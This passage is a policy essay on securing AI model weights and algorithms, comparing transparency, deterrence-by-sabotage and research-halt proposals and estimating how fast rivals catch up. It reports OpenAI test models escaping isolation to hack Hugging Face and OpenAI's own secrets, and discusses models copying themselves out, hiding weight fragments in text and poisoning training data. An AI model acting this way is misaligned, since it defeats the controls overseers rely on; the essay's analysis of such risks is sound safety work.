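In May 2025, early security work removed one possible reason to pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard of protection, ASL-3, before it was sure that the model needed it. The company had judged that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require the standard, but that its successors soon might. Acting early, it wrote, let it develop and test the protections "before we needed them". A critic of early security could say that this is how preparation keeps development going. But a company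 that expected to miss its deadline would have had every incentive to change the rule. About a week before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed what the standard required by adding the exception for some of its own employees that Greenblatt objected to. The 2026 version of the policy also revised the commitment to pause.

Leaving early security work undone would not have guaranteed a stop. A company may not recognise how dangerous its model is, or may recognise it but keep training because it expects a competitor to take its place. A company willing to stop only when it is comfortably ahead is especially unlikely to stop once it suspects that a rival has stolen its best model. A government could impose a halt, but if it feared falling behind, it might prefer to let the company build its defences while training continued. Developers can stop at short notice. OpenAI paused some of its training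 in the summer of 2026, but only for two weeks and after its own agents had attacked another company.

If the stop did come, it might come before AI could do much of the safety research. Bostrom gives another reason to prefer a later stop. Some of the controls an AI system needs may be impossible to design or install until the rest of the system is nearly complete. If those controls take six months, the developer needs to be able to pause for six months at the end. A long halt to build defences around an earlier model would not provide that time, and competitors could use the halt to catch up.

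Stopping early would still have some value. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that when development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI systems for safety work before better ones replace it. By the same reasoning, stopping at any generation gives researchers longer to use it. How much they gain depends on how useful those systems are and whether researchers are allowed to use them at all. A company that took the danger of theft seriously enough to stop might also refuse to run the model until its defences were ready, in which case its safety researchers couldn't use it either.

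## Proposals that protect some things and expose others

Levin's pairing of secure weights with public progress and Habryka's fear of ignorance are both compatible with a policy that protects some things and deliberately opens up others. Three detailed proposals take this approach but differ on which things belong in each group.

*AI 2040* would keep trained models safe from the most capable states and publish nearly all the research behind them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) would keep models from terrorists but leave rival superpowers able to spy on and sabotage each other's projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop the research, so that few new secrets arise.

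### Public research and guarded weights

*AI 2040*, whose lead author is Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, came out in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized its proposals as slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox that the first principle is to buy time and the second is "total research transparency".

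Under the plan, any arrangement must meet three conditions. First, the American and Chinese governments must each be able to verify how the other is using its chips. Second, model weights must be safe from theft by states, because a leak would speed up covert projects and make misuse more likely. The project does not think either effect would necessarily be fatal, but it expects protecting weights from states to become necessary once models are as capable as top human experts. Third, the public must still be able to use the best models, because people learn much more from using a model than from reading a summary of its test results.

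It then compares four regimes, each with a boundary around the data centres where companies develop new models. The regimes differ in who and what may cross that boundary.

| Regime | People | What may leave | Algorithms leaked (rough guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone may buy computing time inside and run experiments | Almost all research; weights may go only to the data centres that serve users | 67% |
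| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors work inside, but come and go | Weights for serving users; reports that both governments have approved and partly censored | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors live on site and may not leave or send messages out | Weights for serving users | 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody does large-scale AI research | No new research exists to leave | No estimate |

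The project recommends the first option. Companies would still own the data centres, but American and Chinese monitors would make sure each company logged its work. Weights, some training data and a few other sensitive items would go into a sealed database that no human could read. Everything else, including code and the written reasoning of AI systems, would go into a second database from which anyone could request material. As Planned Obsolescence points out, this would keep weights even from the researchers, which is stricter than the employee policy Greenblatt criticised.

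A cap of about 1 megabyte per second on outgoing data would protect the sealed database. A megabyte holds roughly the text of a long novel, so code and reports could still leave easily. People would bid for the capacity at auction, and a copy of everything that left would go into a free public database.

Even under the cap, a thief could extract two terabytes of weights in about 23 days, compared with 230 days under the limit of 100 kilobytes a second described earlier. The plan therefore depends heavily on the auction and the public copy, which would force a thief to outbid everyone else for weeks and disguise the weights as ordinary research in a database that anyone could inspect. The cap also cannot apply to the connection that carries finished weights to the data centres serving users. Those sites need strong security, and the plan would let only verified model outputs leave them.

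Under filtered transparency, secrets would leak mainly through people. According to the project, researchers and auditors who went home regularly would almost certainly report most of the algorithms to their governments. Algorithmic security prevents this by keeping them inside. It also blocks their reports, because somebody could hide coded fragments of the weights in the text. This regime keeps secrets best, but nobody outside can supervise the work. Governments would have to rely completely on a few isolated auditors to judge whether it is safe.

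The project calls its leak estimates very rough, says that its members are not security experts, and would like experts to make their own estimates. Publication does not leak all progress, because a huge library of training tasks or a method built around particular hardware is hard to pass on, unlike a new model design. If the estimates are about right, filtered transparency is a poor tradeoff, because it gives up public scrutiny but cuts leaks by less than a third compared with full publication. Algorithmic security would protect most secrets, but the project considers SL5 protection for algorithms incredibly difficult.

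Its main answer to leaks is to develop fewer new algorithms and let AI improve mainly through more chips. For a rough calculation of the effect, suppose algorithms would otherwise become 81 times more efficient during the agreement, which is four years of progress at the threefold yearly rate given earlier, and treat the leak estimates as shares of the doublings involved. A covert project would then gain a factor of about 19 under total transparency, 8 under filtered transparency and just under 2 under algorithmic security. If regulators held progress to a factor of nine, the covert project would gain a factor of only about 4 even with everything published, so slowing the research would protect more than filtering it.

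### Bad rules or hidden projects

The choice between these regimes depends on whether covert projects or poor regulation is the greater danger. Openness gives covert projects better algorithms, but it also helps regulators by letting more people find mistakes in the rules and in companies' arguments that their models are safe. The AI Futures Project thinks poor regulation is the greater danger, so it recommends total transparency.

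Plan A treats covert projects as a smaller concern because they would have few chips. It assumes that one might have the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, at a time when the world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the Plan A project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. If a single covert project had all of the missing 1.5%, it would have three million chips, or 3% as many as the open research effort. It would be at a large disadvantage even though it could read every published method.

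The handicap would matter much less if somebody discovered a method that needed few chips. The project accepts that such a discovery would immediately be available to any covert effort and that nobody could take it back. The project's judgement therefore depends on regulators anticipating such research and stopping it before it succeeds.

There is a strong case that regulators need this much help, because they would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous and which new model designs to ban. If the information they need is secret, only experts at the regulated companies will have it. Sharing it with rival companies would help, since they would have a reason to report recklessness, but they would still share an interest in weak rules for the whole industry.

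Planned Obsolescence describes auditing without such access. The post is by someone at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, who had just spent months on a report about the risk of companies losing control of their AI. METR had to justify each question in advance by explaining how it related to misalignment. It could ask whether models reasoned in a form that people cannot read, and all four participating companies said that theirs did not. It could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail and then look through the answer for anything relevant. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether the owner knew of any unlocked doors. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group within METR could discuss them.

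Publication would also change what companies want to discover, according to the AI Futures Project. Many researchers think today's models are safer because they reason in readable words, but each company has a reason to explore faster, unreadable alternatives before its competitors do. If competitors could see every method immediately, a company that switched to one of these alternatives would give up some safety for an advantage it could not keep. Under private audits, the company could keep the advantage and would have a reason to persuade the auditors that the method was harmless.

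This proposal applies the prize argument from the previous section to methods alone. It avoids the worst consequence of weak security, because terrorists and covert projects still cannot copy the finished model. But it removes less of the prize, because a company with more chips could train a better model with the same published methods. Rivals would still have reason to compete for chips unless the agreement limited those too.

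The project admits that publication has other drawbacks. A company that couldn't keep its results private might avoid research that could embarrass it, such as tests for misbehaviour. The project calls this a risk of "safety theater". It also expects leading AI companies and much of the American executive branch to oppose the plan. Planned Obsolescence would welcome total transparency but calls it "a very tall order", because the world's most powerful companies would have to give up extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. The post expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, and warns that anything less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether AI systems deserve trust.

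Early spending on protecting weights would still be useful under the agreement in *AI 2040*, but spending on isolating researchers and vetting their contacts would protect secrets that would be published under the agreement. Those secrets might still be worth guarding until the agreement was signed, because a government can offer to share only what its rival does not already have. But a country that had spent heavily to keep them might be less willing to share them. In a debate with a critic of the plan, an author from the AI Futures Project said that the party falling behind will generally have more reason to want a deal than the party in the lead.

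The plan would expose users as well as researchers. The critic in that debate argues that governments could read almost everything people ask AI systems to do, because the plan gives them physical access to the machines. The plan guarantees that some machines will keep no record of users' requests, but by the critic's figures the full guarantee could eventually cover the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, about one-millionth of the 100 billion that would run without any guarantee. The author replied that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, and that Plan A would still work reasonably well if far more use were private. This suggests the privacy problem is fixable, but nothing in the plan would force the two governments to fix it if they found the access useful.

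If the agreement collapsed, everyone would have the same published methods and the world would have an enormous stock of chips. Tom Davidson, who has written about how AI could help a small group seize power, calls these chips "dry tinder". *additional research for plan a* explains his worry that governments could quickly redirect the chips to dangerous research, and suggests that a version of the plan could limit chips instead of algorithms. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, someone who had worked on the scenario favoured such a version and thought it might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. But it would make leaks more serious, because more of the progress would come from algorithms, which are hard to contain, and a covert project's hidden chips would make up a larger share of the world's total.

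### Leaving rivals able to sabotage

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. They predict that if one state is close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals will try to disable the project, because they are in danger whether that state keeps control of the AI or loses it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the superpowers. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to bid for dominance.

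The attacks range from mild to extreme. Spies might read a laboratory's messages. Hackers or bribed employees might secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If that failed, a state could openly attack the computers or power supply, and then use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues put the theft of weights at the same level of escalation as covert sabotage, so in their scheme it is one of a state's milder responses.

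Hendrycks and colleagues compare strong defences to missile shields to explain why they might be dangerous. During the Cold War, each superpower held back from a nuclear attack because it expected retaliation. A shield that stopped the retaliation could have made attacking first look attractive, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences. Similarly, a state would be free to finish an AI project that nobody could disable. Its rivals might attack while they still could, and even rumours of fortification could frighten them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to harden their data centres. They also doubt that hardening would work, since building underground would take three to five times as long as usual and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

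The comparison is about physical protection, but it extends to computer security because theft and sabotage often need the same access. An employee who can copy a model may also be able to damage it. SL5's isolated networks and strict vetting would make both harder, but they would not stop a missile. A frightened rival that could no longer interfere quietly would have only more violent options. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that moving researchers to isolated sites would increase the risk of escalation. Strong security may therefore leave the deterrent in place but make it much more dangerous to use.

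Some protective measures should weaken deterrence less than others. A government that accepted this argument could cap outgoing data, which would not hinder sabotage, but leave weak controls over who may start or alter a training run. That would be a serious risk, because criminals, disgruntled employees or a misaligned model could exploit the same weak controls. A saboteur who only wanted a training run to fail might instead produce a model that behaved in ways its developers did not expect.

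Hendrycks and colleagues would protect weights against well-funded terrorists and employees who want to release a model for ideological reasons, a level of security close to RAND's SL3. They consider protection against superpowers implausible because it could take years of extreme effort and would drive away foreign researchers. At most American AI companies, at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals. They also think the public release of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than its theft by a rival superpower. Nobody could reverse the release, and terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to use such a model to make a biological weapon.

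It may be hard to keep a model from terrorists while leaving it exposed to superpowers. Once a superpower has stolen the model, its safety also depends on that superpower's security, because a terrorist group needs only one careless holder to steal from. A rival that steals a model can also use it to seek dominance itself, as in Levin's example. Leaving weights within a superpower's reach is therefore reasonable only if the threat of sabotage restrains the thief as well as the original developer.

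Sabotage can restrain anyone only if states know when to use it. The critic who debated the AI Futures Project explains this problem most clearly, in response to a similar threat in *AI 2040*. Under that plan, each country could destroy the other's AI chips but would lose its own as a result. The critic points out that nuclear deterrence relies on an unmistakable signal. Radar can detect missiles after launch, and both sides know this. The signs of an approaching AI takeover would be more like the verdict of a panel of experts who are notorious for disagreeing. A government might therefore expect its rival to use the threat for some other reason, perhaps because the rival's economy depended less on AI chips or its leader was unstable.

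The objection applies at least as strongly to the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, because some of the sabotage they recommend is meant to look like an accident. They say that training runs are so unpredictable that an attack could pass for an ordinary failure. Disguising the attack helps the attacker avoid a crisis, but a state that does not know it has been attacked cannot learn what the limit is. They also say that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge. A state would therefore have to announce its limits clearly and then enforce them in secret, which might work for a while but could easily lead to misunderstanding.

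Hendrycks and colleagues address part of the problem in their proposals. They think that spying on most AI companies is easy, and that a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or the messaging program Slack would be enough to do it. States could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they would not have to rely on spies or attack data centres that only serve consumers. Eventually an AI inspector might examine a project and report only whether it was following the rules, although Hendrycks and colleagues call this speculative.

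These measures would let a state see what its rival was doing, but it would still have to decide when to act. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list setting thresholds for escalation among the problems with no neat technical solution. *AI 2040* shows how hard this could be even when nothing is hidden. In the scenario, a Chinese company in 2031 finds a promising way for models to learn on the job, and the whole world sees the results. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other before they agree. The critic asks why any country would put its economy at a rival's mercy without better rules for settling such disputes. The author from the AI Futures Project replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure, but still thought its loose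 arrangement was a significant improvement on having none.

Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention that states could agree on joint off-switches for AI projects, which would reduce the conflict between deterrence and security. If each state could stop the other's work this way, neither would need to leave its laboratories open to hackers, and both could protect their weights as strongly as they liked. Strong security would be fairly harmless to deterrence once such an agreement was in place, but a state that hurried to make its laboratories impenetrable beforehand might appear to be preparing the bid for dominance that its rivals had threatened to stop.

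### Stopping the research

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, possibly lasting decades. Hendrycks and colleagues had dismissed voluntary halts because armies want the dangerous capabilities and each side would continue in secret. Scher and colleagues address this objection with inspections, sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt a forbidden project. Their agreement would also move AI chips into declared sites, partly because such sites are easier to disable. The halt therefore depends on some of the vulnerability that proponents of deterrence want to preserve.

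The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep up to 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside the declared sites. With those chips, a run would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

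A halt of this kind would remove much of the reason for protecting new methods, because few people would be developing any. It would also make existing models more tempting to steal, because the best one could remain the best for decades. Limits on training would not stop anyone from copying that model, and a thief with hidden chips could then run it or train it further.

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues can do little about models whose weights are already public. They count between 50 and 100 models that, as of mid-2025, had used more training than the agreement would allow, and many of these are free to download. The agreement would let people keep using them but would ban further training above 10²³ operations. This might be enough if the models could not do much AI research themselves, and Scher and colleagues thought the models of August 2025 could not. They want the halt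 to begin before that changes, because governments would otherwise have to monitor what people do with existing models, which would be much more intrusive. A later halt would start with more capable models, so protecting their weights would matter more.

Known methods would also need protection, along with any that researchers discovered despite the ban. Scher and colleagues use the same estimate of threefold yearly progress as before. At that rate, training would become a hundred times more efficient in a little over four years. A run small enough to escape monitoring could then match a model that had needed a forbidden run when the halt began. A single breakthrough could shorten this time, since Scher and colleagues credit the transformer alone with a sevenfold saving.

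For this reason the agreement would ban conducting, funding, teaching or publishing the most dangerous research. The proposal cites as precedent a 1946 American law that made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone discovered it. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The halt would therefore still require, for as long as it lasted, some of the burdensome control over people that protecting algorithmic secrets requires.

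The inspections would create new secrets to protect. Anyone planning a monitored run would have to show inspectors all the code and data and, on request, give them copies of the model, including the finished version. The data might contain medical records, trade secrets or classified information. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors examine it only under supervision, keep a log of what they saw, and forbid them to remove storage devices. Military and intelligence sites could have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring. These precautions would help, but the international body running the inspections would still collect material from many countries, which would make it an obvious target for spies. If it could also switch chips off remotely, as the draft allows, an intruder could shut down the AI services of whole countries.

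Nearly all of this protection would also be useful before a halt, but little of it involves one company hiding its work from another. The protection would have to keep weights and dangerous methods away from covert projects while letting inspectors see what they needed. A laboratory that built SL5 defences without providing for foreign inspectors might have to rebuild some of those defences when the halt began.

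*AI 2040* proposes publishing nearly all research, while the MIRI proposal would make publishing some of it illegal. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post defended a position close to MIRI's. The commenter argued that AI has advanced largely because researchers freely shared their discoveries, so restricting this exchange would be the most powerful way available to slow it. Under the commenter's proposal, American and Chinese officials would be constantly present in each other's laboratories, and only researchers with security clearance could learn advanced methods. The project replied that this would have some benefits but would probably make the public worse at judging the risks of AI, and that restricting speech is generally a bad idea. It was open to stronger restrictions if there were enough political support and a way to limit the damage.

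Both sides are partly right, because secrecy would slow research but also leave fewer people able to notice that the rules were wrong. Another participant saw a problem with the commenter's plan that slower research would not solve. If somebody discovered how to build superintelligence with few chips, U.S. and Chinese officials would know, but the public would not. Each government could then use the method in secret, and would probably be better able to hide the project than anyone else. The commenter still preferred that outcome to publishing the method, but put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95% even if only the two governments had it.

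## How much theft matters, and whether security can be ready in time

Levin assumes that Y would need at least 12 months to build its own version of X's model, and almost all the value of security in his example comes from those months. If real rivals catch up faster, theft matters less than he supposes. Most of the arguments on both sides also depend on a developer being able to stop a capable state from stealing its work, which no AI company has yet shown it can do.

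### How quickly rivals catch up

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how much time a theft saves. Developers keep the weights of closed models private but publish those of open-weight models, so anyone can download and run them. Suppose the best open-weight model today matches the best closed model of four months ago. A state that stole the closed model when it appeared had it four months before it could have downloaded a similar model for free.

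*Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research organisation Epoch AI, reported an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI measured the second lag on an index that combines many tests, where the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored about 152, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 153 five months earlier.

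In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models on hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from February. In simulated attacks on a whole network, it got only as far as a model from the previous November. The institute warned against inferring anything about other capabilities from these results.

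The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares results from 17 tests and finds that open-weight models lag much further behind closed ones on tests whose questions are private. It attributes this to developers of open-weight models letting public test questions into their training data, or tuning their models to do well on them. If so, the lag on real work may be longer still. However, the private tests may be unfair to open-weight models. Testers often run these models through outside providers, whose versions can perform worse, and some closed developers have had access to supposedly private questions.

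| Source and type of test | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, overall | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, hacking | most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
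| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

It is not clear whether the lag is growing. AISI found that it had narrowed on hacking tasks, while the LessWrong post found that it had grown since January 2025. But every estimate of the lag is shorter than the 12 months in Levin's example.

Y's two steps to superintelligence would take ten months after a theft, or 14 if Y first had to spend four months rebuilding X's model. X needs eight months at full speed, so security would raise the share of computing power it could spare for safety from 20% to 43%. If rebuilding took ten months, the share would be 60%. Securing the weights helps less when Y can rebuild the model quickly, but even a four-month delay could double the share that goes to safety.

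The published lag may also understate how much time is at stake. It compares released models, and a company may use its best model internally for months before releasing it. Some followers probably keep up by training on the answers of released models, which they can't do with an unreleased one. Four months will also matter more once AI does most of the research. In Levin's example, X needs only four months at full speed to complete a step, so a rival four months behind could find X already using the next generation.

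But security doesn't slow competitors that don't need to steal, and some of them are close behind. In early 2025, Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition.

### What a thief gains

Chinese developers have stayed this close with far less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay concludes that such companies probably could not make up a tenfold disadvantage by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' models, though it notes that the evidence is limited.

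Methods spread quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less computing power. But even a company that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would move further ahead in that time. The leaders can also copy the followers, especially when the followers publish their work.

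Aschenbrenner thinks algorithmic secrets are worth much more, the equivalent of ten to a hundred times as much computing power. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI considers what spreads through gossip, job changes and public clues. A spy who could read a laboratory's code and internal documents would learn more, and learn it before the laboratory released anything. The ease of ordinary copying is therefore weak evidence that espionage adds little, but it does mean that many secrets would still leak if spies were stopped.

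Stolen weights are especially valuable to a rival short of chips, because they save it a training run. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese company DeepSeek, told investors in remarks leaked in July 2026 that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model. Huawei could give him only 16,000. Stealing a leading model would let DeepSeek have one without getting the other 184,000 chips.

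He would then need chips to use it. Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times DeepSeek's total effective computing power. If Y has an eighth of X's computing power, then by Levin's ranges X would have at least 16 months even after a theft, and could spend half its computing power on safety. The Chinese government could improve Y's position by pooling the country's chips, since Huawei expected to be able to make 750,000 that year.

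Chips are hard to steal over a network, and there are easier ways to get them. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, says that the chips used to train Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, were smuggled into China or rented remotely in Thailand. A laboratory's security cannot prevent either. The gap in computing power may also widen. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If followers cannot match this growth, they will take longer to catch up, and stolen weights will save them more time.

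### Thefts and copies

No confirmed theft of a leading model's weights seems to have become public in 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence that none took place. Ladish said in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that most targets on leaked lists from the US National Security Agency never appear in public reports of break-ins. In 2024, he expected that states had already stolen important secrets from AI companies.

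Copying a model through its outputs is much easier to observe, because the copier has to send many queries to the developer's service. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its Claude models. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, and that about 4 billion can be enough to transfer much of a model's ability. In 2026, Kratsios accused Moonshot of using the outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. Both accusers have an interest in the matter, and Transformer points out that outsiders don't know how much of Kimi's ability comes from copying.

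Copies made this way are imperfect. On a difficult science test, DeepSeek's R1 model scored 72%, a smaller model trained on its answers scored 62%, and a very small one scored 34%. Epoch AI guesses that copying could let a company approach the leaders' general abilities with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. It also expects that followers would still have to do much of their own training by trial and error.

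A joint British and American test of Kimi K3 suggests another limit. It used 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The leading American models gained full control in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none, although Kimi did well on general tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi's developer, Moonshot, trained it largely on Claude's answers. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little about hacking for Kimi to learn from. Another possible explanation is that Moonshot put less effort into hacking.

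If the explanation is right, a developer can keep copiers from getting a dangerous ability by refusing to sell it. Someone who stole the weights would get that ability anyway, because removing a model's safeguards costs little. Weight security therefore protects the most when companies withhold their best models or some of those models' abilities, and much less when anyone can buy a model's full abilities and train on its answers.

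Copying may also become cheaper. In *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, Townsend (2026) describes a flaw in an OpenAI process that let researchers move reasoning traces, which record a model's intermediate steps, from one model to another. Xint, which reported the flaw, thinks it could have made copying a rival's model less expensive. An attacker could have exploited the flaw without access to the model's weights.

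### What companies have promised and built

In 2024, Ladish guessed that most leading laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. Outsiders have little way of checking a company's security, so it is hard to know how much the laboratories have improved since then.

The plans that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published in 2025 did not reach SL5. Google DeepMind's framework recommended about SL4 for AI that could do AI research with almost no human involvement, and about SL3 for models slightly below that. OpenAI described a high standard of security without saying which attackers it should stop, and left a stricter one for later. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did not aim to protect against state programmes that targeted the company specifically. Its next standard was supposed to stop states, but Anthropic had not yet worked out what that would involve. All three also left themselves room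 to do less if their competitors did less.

After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 over fears about hacking, *Closing the AI Security Gap* argued that companies' security still did not match the abilities of the models they used internally. It warned that outsiders could steal such a model, and that the model could also try to copy itself out of the company's systems.

OpenAI had a serious failure of this kind in July 2026, when models it was testing without internet access got online and broke into Hugging Face (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*). International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, a term that usually means passwords and access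 keys. Nobody reported that they took model weights, but a company that cannot contain its own models during a test is probably some way from being able to stop a top-priority state operation.

Some of what RAND recommended for SL5 did not exist when it wrote its report. It recommended developing devices like those banks use to guard encryption keys, adapted so that a model could run while its weights stayed protected. It also recommended that laboratories write their own software or get it only from extremely reliable suppliers. Laboratories use many outside programs, some maintained by volunteers. If a laboratory replaced these with its own, few people would have used the new programs, and attackers might be the first to find their flaws. SL5 would not stop all tampering, because laboratories have to bring in huge amounts of training data, and an attacker could hide harmful examples in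 it.

Governments have failed to protect things that mattered greatly to them. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose designs he says cost the United States more than $50 billion. China got many of the plans by breaking into less secure contractors and using their access to reach others. An AI company also depends on many suppliers. A thief has plenty of reason to spend heavily. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost around a billion dollars, about a tenth of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter.

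Brundage thinks these failures make people too pessimistic. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on an American city, although some groups would like to. Companies also routinely protect the encryption keys for secure internet connections, even though billions of people use those connections. He expects that weights can be protected in a similar way, but thinks most algorithmic secrets would cost too much to protect.

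His standard for success is that stealing the weights should cost much more than recreating them. This standard is easier to meet when catching up is easy, because a thief who could build the same model within four months has little reason to spend a year breaking in, but meeting it would also be worth less.

Better AI could help attackers or defenders. *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* argues that developers will have very capable AI by the time they need to stop state attackers, and that it could let them take precautions that are too expensive now. If so, much of today's preparation might be wasted. Lahav, who runs the security company Irregular, agrees in *The End-State Fallacy* that AI may eventually favour defence, but thinks it is currently helping attackers more.

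Recent evidence supports Lahav's view of the next few years. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 per attack, before users received the fixes. RAND chose its protective measures with the attackers of 2024 in mind. If criminals can buy attacks this cheaply, the measures RAND proposed for SL3 may no longer stop them, and companies may have to improve their security just to stay at the same level.

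### What strict security costs research

Under strict security, researchers wait for permission to run experiments or use new tools. They see fewer results from other teams and can discuss ideas with fewer colleagues. The company may also forbid them to use its newest models as assistants, just when those models would help most.

This may slow safety research more than other research. Much safety research tests the most capable model available, to see how it responds to different training or whether it can evade monitoring. So many researchers need access to the model the company most wants to protect. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, can produce large amounts of data that might reveal the weights, so limits on outgoing data could hinder it in particular.

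Strict security would hurt safety research more than the development of new models, but how much more is uncertain. Researchers who build new models also need access to the latest one, and they usually need more machines. Safety researchers who study a model's answers could work through an interface that does not release the weights. The greatest losses would probably be in interpretability and in work by outside researchers, whom a locked-down laboratory might not admit at all.

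Weak security can also waste safety research. Braun writes in *In which worlds would AI Control prevent significant harm?* that people working on AI safety often accept that security is important but do not think it affects their own work. His example is AI control, which means getting useful work from a possibly misaligned AI while preventing it from doing harm. He argues that, given the state of security, control may achieve less than its supporters expect. A company's precautions apply only to its own copy of the model, and, as Ladish points out, a government desperate enough to steal a model is unlikely to be careful with it.

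Brundage thinks companies could reduce the cost by sharing the work. Governments and charitable funders could pay for research that every company needs, and companies could publish what they learn. One of his two priorities is confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it but did not yet work well enough for the largest models. The other is public designs for interfaces that let staff use and adjust a model without being able to steal it.

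He compares this with nuclear weapons, where countries with better safeguards help others secure their stockpiles because almost nobody benefits from poorly guarded weapons. American and Russian officials did this when the Soviet Union collapsed. A design for protecting weights could similarly be shared with a rival without revealing how to train a model. Sharing would make good security cheaper to build, but it would do less to reduce the daily delays, which depend on how many people need access and how closely the company watches them.

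### Which work to start early

The long preparation time is the best reason to start early, but building protection is different from operating under it. Suppose strict security slows a company's research by a tenth, and the company adopts it two years before its models require it. If its competitors continue at full speed, it loses 2.4 months of its lead. At a slowdown of about 17%, it loses four months, which is as much as a thief would gain if Epoch AI's estimate of the lag is right. If rivals needed ten months to catch up, the slowdown could reach about 42% before the company lost more of its lead to security than it would have lost to theft.

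A company should therefore build the hardware and interfaces early but delay the most disruptive rules. It would still need to test the whole system on a small project. If it switched everything on at once, staff would be unable to do their jobs and would demand exceptions that an attacker could use.

The value of a company's security also depends on how secure its competitors are. A state that cannot steal from the leader can steal from the company in second place. If that company is two months behind and poorly protected, perfect security at the leader preserves at most two months of lead time. Bringing all the leading companies up to SL4 might therefore preserve more lead time than spending the same money to get one of them to SL5.

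## Whether rivals race harder when they cannot see or copy each other's models

Both sides of the dispute about security predict how frightened governments will behave. Habryka expects a government that cannot see its rival's model to assume the worst, while Levin expects a government whose own model has leaked to abandon caution. No state has been in either position with AI powerful enough to matter, so the evidence comes from mathematical models, small experiments and role-playing games.

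### A race between two teams

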